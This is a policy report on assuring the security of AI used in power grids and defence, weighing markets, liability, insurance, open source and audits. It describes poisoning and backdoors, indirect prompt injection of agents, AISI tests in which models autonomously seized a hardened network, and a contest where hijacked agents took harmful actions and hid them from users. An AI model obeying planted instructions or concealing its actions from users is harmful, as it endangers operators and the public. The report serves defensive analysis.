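# Security assurance for defence and critical-infrastructure AI: markets, open source and voluntary standards compared with mandatory audits and state control

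## What has to be secured, and who can check it

Security assurance is evidence that lets someone other than a system's developer rely on a claim that the system is secure. Most software buyers manage with little of it. They install updates, and they complain or change supplier when something breaks. Armed forces, electricity companies and water utilities can rely less on these remedies, because a security failure in their systems can kill people or stop an essential service. They are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) that few of them can inspect.

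Several mechanisms might supply the missing evidence. Customers may favour secure suppliers, and courts and insurers may make careless ones pay. Outsiders can read open-source code. Standards bodies publish voluntary standards, auditors check firms against stated criteria, and regulators write binding rules. A state can also decide who may supply a system.

### An AI tool in a control room

Control room operators watch the flow of electricity across a region and have very little time to respond when a line or power station fails. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that give these operators recommendations in real time. The US Department of Energy is funding tools with the same purpose through its Genesis Mission (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*,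 2026).

Suppose a utility buys an AI system to help run its power grid. A forecasting model predicts demand and flags lines close to overload, while a language model reads maintenance notes and weather bulletins and drafts advice for the operator. The system has five parts, and someone could attack any of them.

- The forecasting model learns from years of recorded demand, voltages and outages. An attacker who can alter those training data can poison them, so that the model comes to treat the signs of an overload as normal. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger of the attacker's choosing is present.
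- The model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, sit in a file, and whoever steals the file can run the model. The thief can then rehearse in private, trying inputs until one reliably misleads it.
- Around the models lies ordinary software, much of it libraries that the supplier did not write. If an attacker slips malicious code into one of these dependencies, every product that installs the update takes the code in.
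- The language model connects to other tools: a ticket system, a mailbox, perhaps the program that sends switching requests. In agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the AI agent reads, such as a contractor's maintenance note, and the agent acts on them as if the operator had given them. How bad this gets depends on what the connected tools can do.
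- Someone with access to a chip or server in the factory, in transit or during repair can tamper with the hardware. Firmware and circuits work beneath the operating system, so security software on the machine may find nothing wrong.

No single party can see all five. The utility knows its own records and network. The supplier has the weights and source code, unless it rents the model from another company and has only part of them. The chip maker knows the hardware.

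Nine security agencies from seven countries advise operators on this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The agencies tell operators to ask suppliers where their models run and to request a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. A buyer can use the list to find out quickly whether a product contains a component with a known flaw, but not whether the other components are sound. The agencies also warn that if a supplier is secretive, an operator may not know about functions that connect to the outside or change engineering workflows.

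Their main fallback is human oversight. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Yet they expect operators who lean on AI to lose manual skills and to miss what the AI misses. They propose training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a reading from a separate voltage sensor. This works as long as the attacker has not reached that sensor too.

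### Why ordinary software practice falls short

Plenty of office software has most of the same parts, and its makers release it, wait for someone to find the flaws, and patch them. That approach is poorly suited to a control room or a weapons system.

The likely attackers include states, whose intelligence services can spend years on one supplier and leave what they have planted unused until a war. Criminals want money soon and tend to leave hard targets alone. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of state and non-state groups the ability to break into systems.

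Most of the loss from a security failure also falls on people who didn't choose the software. If a flaw in the tool blacks out a city, the supplier may lose a customer and the utility some revenue, but hospitals, shops and households bear much of the rest. Without outside pressure, the supplier and the utility have reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

Control equipment can stay in service for decades, and CISA and its partners note that many sites rely on older machines without standard data formats. Operators cannot shut down a substation for every patch. Incomplete repairs also carry a risk. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model exploited the progress a different model had already made against a target, saving time and money.

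Finally, failures are too rare for anyone to learn much from them. A web shop learns its weak points from frequent fraud attempts, but cyberattacks that cut off electricity are so few that engineers still study the ones in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. A year without incidents gives an operator little evidence of security, since a system with an unused backdoor looks the same from the control room as a secure one. Armed forces also classify many of their incidents, so other buyers may never hear of them.

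### What an automated attack now costs

The shortage of skilled attackers long gave some protection, but that protection is weakening. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports results from its hardest simulated network to date. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It had no deliberate way in, unlike earlier AISI networks, which had a weak path for the models to find.

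AISI built its hardened cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The defences included separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each AI model started with a network connection but no account on any of the domains. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and it worked without human help.

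Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of model time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

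The pace of change is also striking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier test, The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI recorded success in 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions in the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security staff, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. However, the network had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems found in most organisations, which probably helped the defender.

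The absence of defenders looks like the most serious of these caveats, but real defenders do not always notice an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which CISA staff, playing the attacker, gained domain-level control at two real infrastructure organisations. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, though two organisations are a very small sample.

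The caveat about safeguards holds only while models this capable stay behind a provider's controls. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by about seven months. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, someone could download a model able to break it by about the middle of 2027, although AISI has cautioned that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. A long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

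Industrial control systems also differ from office networks, and there is less evidence about them. A later version of Claude Mythos solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The models still fail on some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests by the security firm Irregular on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the top "Elite" class.

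Outside the laboratory, attackers seem to be doing familiar things faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit. Faster attacks undermine a common reason for leaving a flaw unfixed, which is that an expert would need weeks to find and use it.

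### Requirement and verification

If attacks are cheap, testing for them is too. A utility with access to a capable model could spend a few hundred dollars probing a copy of its own network. Who should do the probing and what should count as a pass are separate choices, though people often treat them as one by framing the matter as standards versus audits.

A requirement states what a firm must do or achieve, and verification is checking that the firm has done it. For example, the CISA guidance encourages operators to push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. A regulator could make this advice binding without changing the engineering. Either way, somebody has to check that the operator has followed it. That could be the utility's own engineer reading the firewall settings or an outside tester trying to get through.

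The table gives an example of each combination. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the US defence department's scheme for checking its contractors' information security. NERC CIP is the set of mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the North American high-voltage power system. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives these standards legal force in the United States. Under that section, the federal energy regulator certified NERC, which writes the standards, as the country's electric reliability organisation in 2006, according to NERC's comments to the Department of Energy.

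| | The firm checks itself | An independent body checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary requirement** | A utility adopts the CISA guidance and reviews its own control room against it | A supplier hires an outside body to certify it against ISO/IEC 27001 |
| **Binding requirement** | A US defence contractor attests to its own compliance under the self-assessed part of CMMC | Auditors inspect a power company against NERC CIP |

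Making a requirement binding changes the consequences for a firm that ignores it, while an independent check allows someone outside the firm to discover the failure. A government that makes requirements binding but lets firms check themselves may collect many signed statements and learn little from them. A voluntary scheme with a demanding outside test can reveal more than a law under which every firm assesses its own compliance.

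Auditors divide checks more finely, by who does them. In first-party checking, an organisation examines itself. OpenAI did this when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of that threshold includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Self-attestation, a firm's formal statement that it meets a requirement, relies on first-party checking.

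In second-party checking, the customer examines the supplier, for example when the utility tests the control-room tool before installing it. The customer has a strong motive to find faults but often lacks the weights, source code or staff to do so. A defence ministry can require access in its contract, but a small water company usually has to accept what the supplier offers.

A third-party checker is neither the supplier nor the buyer. AISI's results, for example, supported OpenAI's rating. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

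Whether an organisation is a first, second or third party depends on the claim being checked, so the same organisation can play different roles. A utility that tests its supplier's tool is a second party to the supplier's claim. When the utility tells a regulator that its own control room is secure, the same test becomes part of a first-party check. A state is a second party when it buys a weapon and a third party when it inspects a power company.

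### Three questions for any mechanism

Often nobody learns the true state of a system's security. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to retrace what an AI system had read and done, or why. The infrastructure organisation that missed CISA's intruders could have signed a self-attestation that same week, honestly believing it was secure, and been wrong. The method of checking matters as well as who does it, because reviewing a design and attacking the finished system reveal different faults. Specialists reviewed Zero Energy's architecture, but the finished network still had a router error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

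Whoever finds a flaw may have little to gain by reporting it. A supplier that discovers its model can give dangerous advice may lose sales by disclosing this. CISA and its partners say suppliers should disclose such findings, but their guidance doesn't change suppliers' incentives. An outside auditor has a milder form of the same problem if the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. AISI, a public body with no model to sell, had less to lose from publishing an unwelcome result, even one about a network it had built itself.

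The consequences of a report depend on who acts on it. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which does not oblige any company to act. By contrast, a customer can refuse to pay, an insurer can raise a premium, and a regulator can fine a company or order a repair. Even when an order to switch off an AI tool in a control room is justified, operators must then run the grid without advice they have come to rely on. CISA and its partners therefore want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

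## Competition, liability and insurance: when security pays

Suppliers can have a reason to improve security without any new law, because they fear losing customers. Companies that sell AI to utilities and armed forces compete for a fairly small number of large contracts. If buyers care about security and can compare it, a supplier whose agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email will lose sales to one whose agent ignores them. A security failure also hurts the supplier's reputation with buyers who weren't affected but heard about it.

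Large customers can press suppliers to improve security before anything goes wrong. A defence ministry can require in its contract that a supplier keep an agent's permissions narrow, let the ministry's testers attack the product, and report flaws within days or pay a penalty. These terms help the ministry learn how secure the product is and make hiding a flaw expensive. The Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), which draws on a presentation by Mike Woods of the power-equipment maker GE Vernova, recommends putting AI clauses in procurement contracts and checking components before integrating them. The paper reports that GE Vernova manages tens of thousands of suppliers and that the company's own customers have begun to ask how its use of AI could affect the products they buy.

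Private arrangements can also change faster than law. The European Union adopted its first product liability directive in 1985, and the replacement, which explicitly covers software, applies from 9 December 2026. By contrast, GE Vernova did not need permission to test its own environment with several advanced AI models and look for weaknesses before an attacker did.

### What the security chiefs ask for

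The Internet Security Alliance, a US industry association, set out a version of the incentive-based view in 2026. It put the same four questions to security chiefs from defence, energy, finance, healthcare and information technology. Its president, Larry Clinton, concedes that market forces alone will not produce the security the country needs, because many attackers are funded by states and much of the benefit of a firm's security spending goes to others.

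Clinton therefore wants the government to make security more profitable. He proposes preference in public procurement, legal protection for firms that follow recognised practices, grants and tax incentives for poorer operators, and cyber insurance with a state backstop. Firms would earn these rewards through a certified risk assessment or by meeting sector-specific rules. He adds that a reward must be large enough to change behaviour and must suit the industry, so procurement preference might work best for defence contractors, and lighter regulation for companies that regulators already supervise.

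The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) gives the defence sector's view, based on a presentation by JR Williamson, security chief of the contractor Leidos and chairman of the alliance's board. It ranks eight risks, from AI agents connected to tools at the top to regulation and legal liability at the bottom. It asks for an AI certification scheme, tied to eligibility for contracts, that would measure from the start whether certified firms suffer less harm. It also notes that small suppliers cannot afford to defend themselves continuously with the best models, while state-backed attackers can afford to attack them with those models. Rewarding good security achieves little when a supplier lacks the money to qualify, so the alliance's board also discussed subsidised or shared defences.

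According to Clinton, all five sectors prefer incentives scaled to risk over uniform mandates and report that annual assessments cannot keep up with systems that change between reviews. He stresses that the sectors prepared their reviews separately and answer to different regulators. That makes their agreement on the technical problems informative. Their agreement on policy is weaker evidence, because most companies prefer incentives to mandates and one of the four questions asked for policies that industry could sustain economically. The alliance also used AI tools to extract the common findings. Even the concession about market forces partly serves the alliance's own interests, because the alliance uses it to justify asking for public money.

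### What a buyer cannot see

Rewards and penalties work only if someone can tell a secure product from an insecure one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He borrowed an argument that the economist George Akerlof made about used cars in 1970.

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who picks at random should pay no more than the average, $2,000, but at that price the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then work out that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, although plenty of people would have paid $3,000 for one.

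Two suppliers of control-room software can both advertise rigorous testing. If one spent an extra $5 million on testing but the utility cannot tell, the utility will choose on price or features, and that supplier will not recover the money. The problem is worse than in Akerlof's used-car market, where sellers know what they are selling, because a software supplier may not know that its training data contain a backdoor. Requiring the supplier to disclose everything it knows would not help the buyer in that case, so someone has to inspect the software and its training data.

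A good supplier can try to signal its quality, for instance by offering a warranty or inviting outside testers. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a study on the Bank of Canada's website, models firms that protect their clients' data and can signal how much they spend on that protection. In the model, the firms still underinvest, but a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard or by shifting losses from clients to firms. Both remedies lead to the same level of investment.

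Utilities can also share testing. The alliance's energy paper praises CyTRICS, a US Department of Energy programme in which government experts test industrial equipment submitted by manufacturers. Many utilities can then use the results of one thorough test that none of them could have paid for alone. But submission is voluntary, and the manufacturers with the most flaws to hide have the least reason to take part.

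Anderson also gave an explanation for insecure software that applies even when buyers are well informed. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and customers find it hard to switch, so a company that gets to market early may keep its lead for years. He summed up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational behaviour. A utility that has trained its operators on an AI tool and connected it to its maintenance system faces the same kind of lock-in, and its threat to leave becomes less credible as it comes to depend on the tool.

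### How much a firm will spend

A firm that could see every flaw would still weigh the cost of fixing it against its own losses. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much such a firm should spend. Their model has four ingredients:

- *L*, the potential loss, which is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
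- *v*, the vulnerability, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no security.
- *z*, the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- *S(z, v)*, the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending. Each extra dollar lowers it, but by less than the dollar before.

The firm's expected benefit is the fall in risk times the loss, or [*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L*. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

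A utility that is certain to be attacked and has a vulnerability of 20% might face a breach probability of 0.2/(1 + *z*) if it spends *z* million dollars on security. If a breach would cost *L* million dollars, the total expected cost in millions is 0.2*L*/(1 + *z*) + *z*, which is lowest when *z* = √(0.2*L*) − 1. If a breach would cost the utility $20 million, its best spend is √4 − 1, or $1 million. But if the breach blacks out a city and costs society $500 million in all, the best spend for society is √100 − 1, or $9 million.

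| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to the utility, including spending | Expected cost to society, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $4.0m | $100m |
| $1m | 10% | **$3.0m** | $51m |
| $4m | 4% | $4.8m | $24m |
| $9m | 2% | $9.4m | **$19m** |
| $19m | 1% | $19.2m | $24m |

Raising security spending from $1 million to $9 million would save society $40 million in expected losses. The utility would pay the extra $8 million but get back only $1.6 million, so its managers could understand the risk perfectly and still stop at $1 million, leaving a one-in-ten chance of a blackout. Society can also overspend, since the final $10 million in the last row prevents only $5 million of expected damage.

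Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad classes of breach probability function, a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security. The utility's $1 million is within that limit, at 25% of the $4 million it expects to lose without protection. For some functions, the optimal spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because extremely exposed systems cost too much to protect. A utility might therefore have sound commercial reasons to neglect its weakest substation, even if a hospital depends on it.

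The model covers a single period and a single threat. It assumes that the firm cannot change the probability of an attempted attack and that attackers do not adapt to the defences. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. For these reasons, Gordon and Loeb said that the model was not intended for national assets or catastrophic losses. Nobody knows the breach function of a real control room, and it can change quickly, as the falling cost of attacks in AISI's Zero Energy test showed. The worked example illustrates why private and public budgets differ, but it is not a basis for setting a real one.

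In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House Council of Economic Advisers reached the same view of the private sector in general.

### One weak neighbour

Harm can also spread from one firm to another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) illustrates this with airline baggage. An airline that pays for its own screening is still exposed to bags transferred from airlines that do not. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a suitcase transferred from another airline's flight, so Pan Am could have stopped it only by inspecting every transferred bag.

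Suppose two connected utilities would each lose $20 million in a breach. Each has a 20% chance of being breached through its own systems, and $3 million of security would remove that risk. An unprotected neighbour adds a 50% chance that an intruder gets in through the shared connection. If the neighbour is protected, spending the $3 million saves an expected $4 million. If the neighbour is unprotected, the intruder gets in anyway half the time, so the same spending saves only $2 million, less than it costs.

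Each utility will therefore invest if it expects the other to, but not if it expects the other to hold off. Kunreuther and Heal found these two stable outcomes, in which either everyone invests or no one does, across a wide range of costs and risks. In some settings the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. In the example, a large customer could get both utilities to protect themselves by compelling only one, because the other would then find it worthwhile to follow.

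### Does competition speed up repairs?

Researchers can test these arguments by measuring how long vendors take to fix known flaws. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied vendors whose products shared the same vulnerability and separated two kinds of pressure to patch it. When one vendor publishes a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers, so every other affected vendor has reason to hurry. This threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition for customers, who can compare vendors and punish the slow ones, brought them forward by an average of 52 days. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), confirmed that vendors patched faster when they shared a flaw with other companies, even those in different markets.

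*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examined 586 web browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016 and found that vendors patched faster when fewer companies shared the market. This advantage shrank when one company dominated, and more dominant vendors patched more slowly.

In Jo's theoretical model, browsers are free, so companies compete for users through security alone. A monopolist gains no users by improving security and spends nothing on it. A company spends the most when it has a single rival, because it can win many users from that rival. With ten companies in the market, each competes for a smaller share of users and provides only 60% of the security it would with a single rival. User loyalty weakens the incentive further. If half of all users would never switch, security falls by about 29%.

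The studies can be reconciled, since Arora and colleagues counted how many vendors shared a flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated a single market was. In both, a vendor works harder when it could lose something by being slow. Utilities are more like the loyal users in Jo's model than the ones who switch, because a browser user can change in minutes, while a control room may keep its software for many years.

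Patching speed is also a narrow measure of security. It covers only the time between the discovery of a flaw and the vendor's release of a patch, so it misses backdoors that nobody has noticed and customers' delays in installing patches. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the attack in May 2017, but the malware still spread to English hospitals and Spanish energy companies.

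### A contest to hijack AI agents

More direct evidence about AI comes from a public contest in late 2025, in which contestants tried to hijack AI agents through emails, code, web pages and similar material. The security company Gray Swan ran it with leading AI developers, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models as part of the standards agency NIST.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts by 464 contestants on 13 frontier models. An attempt generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and kept it out of its final reply to the user. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants could not target a particular company. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Success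 rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By then these companies had been competing hard for business customers, but none had produced an agent that could withstand the contest's attackers. The models still differed enough to matter to a buyer. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of hijacking the most robust model and about 8 for the least robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between robustness and general capability, and concluded that the model family and its training mattered more. A utility that simply bought one of the most capable models could have ended up with the one that was easiest to hijack. The contest showed buyers a difference in quality that, in Akerlof's account, sellers can see and buyers can't. CAISI argues in *Insights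 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of the models they might adopt.

It is weaker evidence about whether market pressure made the better models more secure. The organisers did not measure sales or what each company spent on security, and a low rate might reflect demanding customers, worried staff or fear of regulation. In a later test using attacks saved from the contest, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's newer model had clearly improved, but the test cannot show why.

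The rates also don't measure how secure an agent would be in a real control room. Contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers seldom have. But each contestant had only one turn to manipulate the agent, while a deployed agent may read thousands of outside documents a day.

The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and reports that Reflection and other frontier developers are co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. Developers evidently see some benefit in public testing. But sponsorship is voluntary, and utilities can buy AI systems without reading the results.

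### Making the supplier pay

Liability law can give firms an incentive to secure their systems when customers do not. Anderson's evidence came from disputes over cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

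The utility in the worked example would respond in the same way. If courts made it bear $125 million of the $500 million loss, its best level of security spending would rise from $1 million to $4 million and the chance of a breach would fall from 10% to 4%, so even partial liability can close much of the gap. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If bankruptcy limited the utility's loss to $45 million, it would spend $2 million and the chance of a breach would be nearly 7%, however much a court awarded in damages.

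The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies the idea to software. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, victims there cannot yet rely on the directive against a private company.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Software, including AI, counts as a product, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can be liable for failing to supply a security fix. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a hacker exploited the defect.

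Proof is particularly difficult with AI. Clinton reports that nobody can yet reliably reconstruct what information an AI system had, or how its operators had configured it, when it made a past decision. The directive partly allows for this. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

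But the directive covers only some of the losses from a blackout. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. If a defective AI tool causes a blackout and a patient on a home ventilator dies, the family may have a claim. A shop cannot use the directive to recover a day's lost sales, and the utility cannot use it to recover the price of a burnt-out transformer. Businesses have to rely on other national law and on their contracts, in which suppliers often cap their liability.

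Defence suppliers in the United States have additional protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash at sea argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The court did not want juries to second-guess the military's trade-offs between safety and combat performance.

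The duty to warn gives a contractor a reason to report a danger it has already found, but not to search for one, because a contractor that never tests for a backdoor has nothing to warn about. The rule is also hard to apply to AI. A defence ministry can specify what a targeting model should do, but it does not specify the model's weights, so courts would have to decide whether approving the specification amounts to approving the weights. Separately, contractors that lie to the government about their security risk liability under the False Claims Act.

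Clinton's proposed safe harbour for AI would limit liability further, in exchange for good practice. He models it on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which caps the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products at the amount of insurance the Department of Homeland Security requires them to carry. Once a firm has qualified for such a cap, it gains little by reducing its risk further. The incentive to reduce risk must then come from the test for qualifying rather than from the fear of a lawsuit.

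### Can an insurer price a state's attack?

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly premium. An insurer that thinks a utility's security is poor can charge more, demand repairs or refuse cover. It also pays if it is wrong, so it has a stronger reason to judge the security accurately than an auditor whom the utility chose and paid. For ordinary crime, such as ransomware, insurers see enough claims to learn which precautions help.

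Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for some of the risks that matter most to high-stakes AI. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who argued that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024.

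Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. A successful state-backed attack on a national grid could easily fall under this exclusion. Many cyber policies separately exclude failures of power and telecommunications networks. A policyholder may also wait a long time to learn whether it is covered, because somebody must first establish who carried out the attack, and intelligence agencies may hold the best evidence.

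Exclusions for AI have followed. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers, by contrast, have begun to offer AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's, covers AI systems that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment. These policies could reward good security with better terms, but they are too new to have much claims history. A test of average performance may also miss a backdoor.

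Attacks by states are hard to price because they are rare. Suppose a grid operator has gone ten years without a successful attack. The chance of that is 90% if the true risk is 1% a year and 35% if it is 10% a year, so the record doesn't rule out either. For a $500 million loss, the fair annual premium would be $5 million at the lower risk and $50 million at the higher. More history might not show which risk is right, because a state chooses when to attack and the tools keep getting cheaper.

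Insurers also need more money available when many customers can suffer losses at once. For example, an insurer covering 100 utilities, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $100 million, would pay an average of $100 million a year. If the breaches are independent, $400 million will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the utilities use the same AI model and one flaw brings them down together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 25 times as much money available to cover that loss.

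The hijacking contest suggests that AI risks are closer to this second pattern. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An insurer that spreads its business across customers of several AI companies may therefore be less diversified than it thinks. It would struggle to find out because, as Clinton notes, no mechanism exists to show how heavily different sectors depend on the same models and cloud platforms.

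Insurers can still sell limited cover, with a maximum payout they could survive. They cannot reliably price the whole loss from a state attack on a grid, which is why Clinton wants a government backstop. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers pulled back from that risk following the September 2001 attacks. A backstop makes cover available, but it can also undo the incentive that liability created. If courts hold the utility in the worked example responsible for $125 million and the government pays everything above $20 million, the utility's best spend drops from $4 million back to $1 million.

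The government would have to attach conditions to the backstop and check that firms meet them. Nearly all of Clinton's proposals rely on such checks, through independent assessment rather than self-attestation, but he also reports that there are not enough competent assessors.

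## Open-source software: what public inspection finds and misses

Open-source software offers a way around the shortage of assessors, because its developers publish the source code and anyone can inspect it without the supplier's permission. Such inspection also matters to buyers of closed products, because suppliers build on open code. Black Duck, a company that audits software, reported in 2025 that 97% of the commercial codebases it had examined contained open-source components.

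The programmer Eric Raymond argued for openness in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) on the grounds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This protects a utility only if someone reads the code, spots the flaw and reports it, a project maintainer fixes it, and the utility installs the fix.

### Where the chain breaks

Public code often has few readers. OpenSSL encrypts much of the web's traffic, but the flaw known as Heartbleed sat in its code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. At the time, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimates that flaws in large open-source projects survive for more than four years on average.

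Criminals and intelligence services can also read the code, and may keep quiet about the flaws they find. When someone does report a flaw, the maintainer may be a volunteer with no time to deal with it. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so users cannot demand a fix. Even when a fix is available, users can be slow to install it. In 2024 Sonatype, which runs the main repository for Java libraries, reported that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of versions with a notorious flaw that the maintainers had fixed three years earlier.

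In the models used in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002), keeping source code secret does not improve security if it hinders attackers and defenders equally. This is because the time needed to find the next flaw in a large system grows in proportion to the testing it has already had. Suppose defenders have tested an open system for a million hours, and an attacker would need another million to find a flaw they missed. If closing the source makes every search ten times slower, the defenders' million hours achieve only as much as 100,000 hours on open code. An attacker with the source would then need another 100,000 hours to find a flaw, but without it still needs a million.

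Open source code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. These effects cancel only if both sides gain equally and maintainers fix the flaws that defenders find. Secrecy favours defenders when a closed supplier's staff can read code that attackers cannot. A project with many skilled volunteers may be more secure if its code is open. Defenders' testing does not improve security if nobody repairs the flaws they find.

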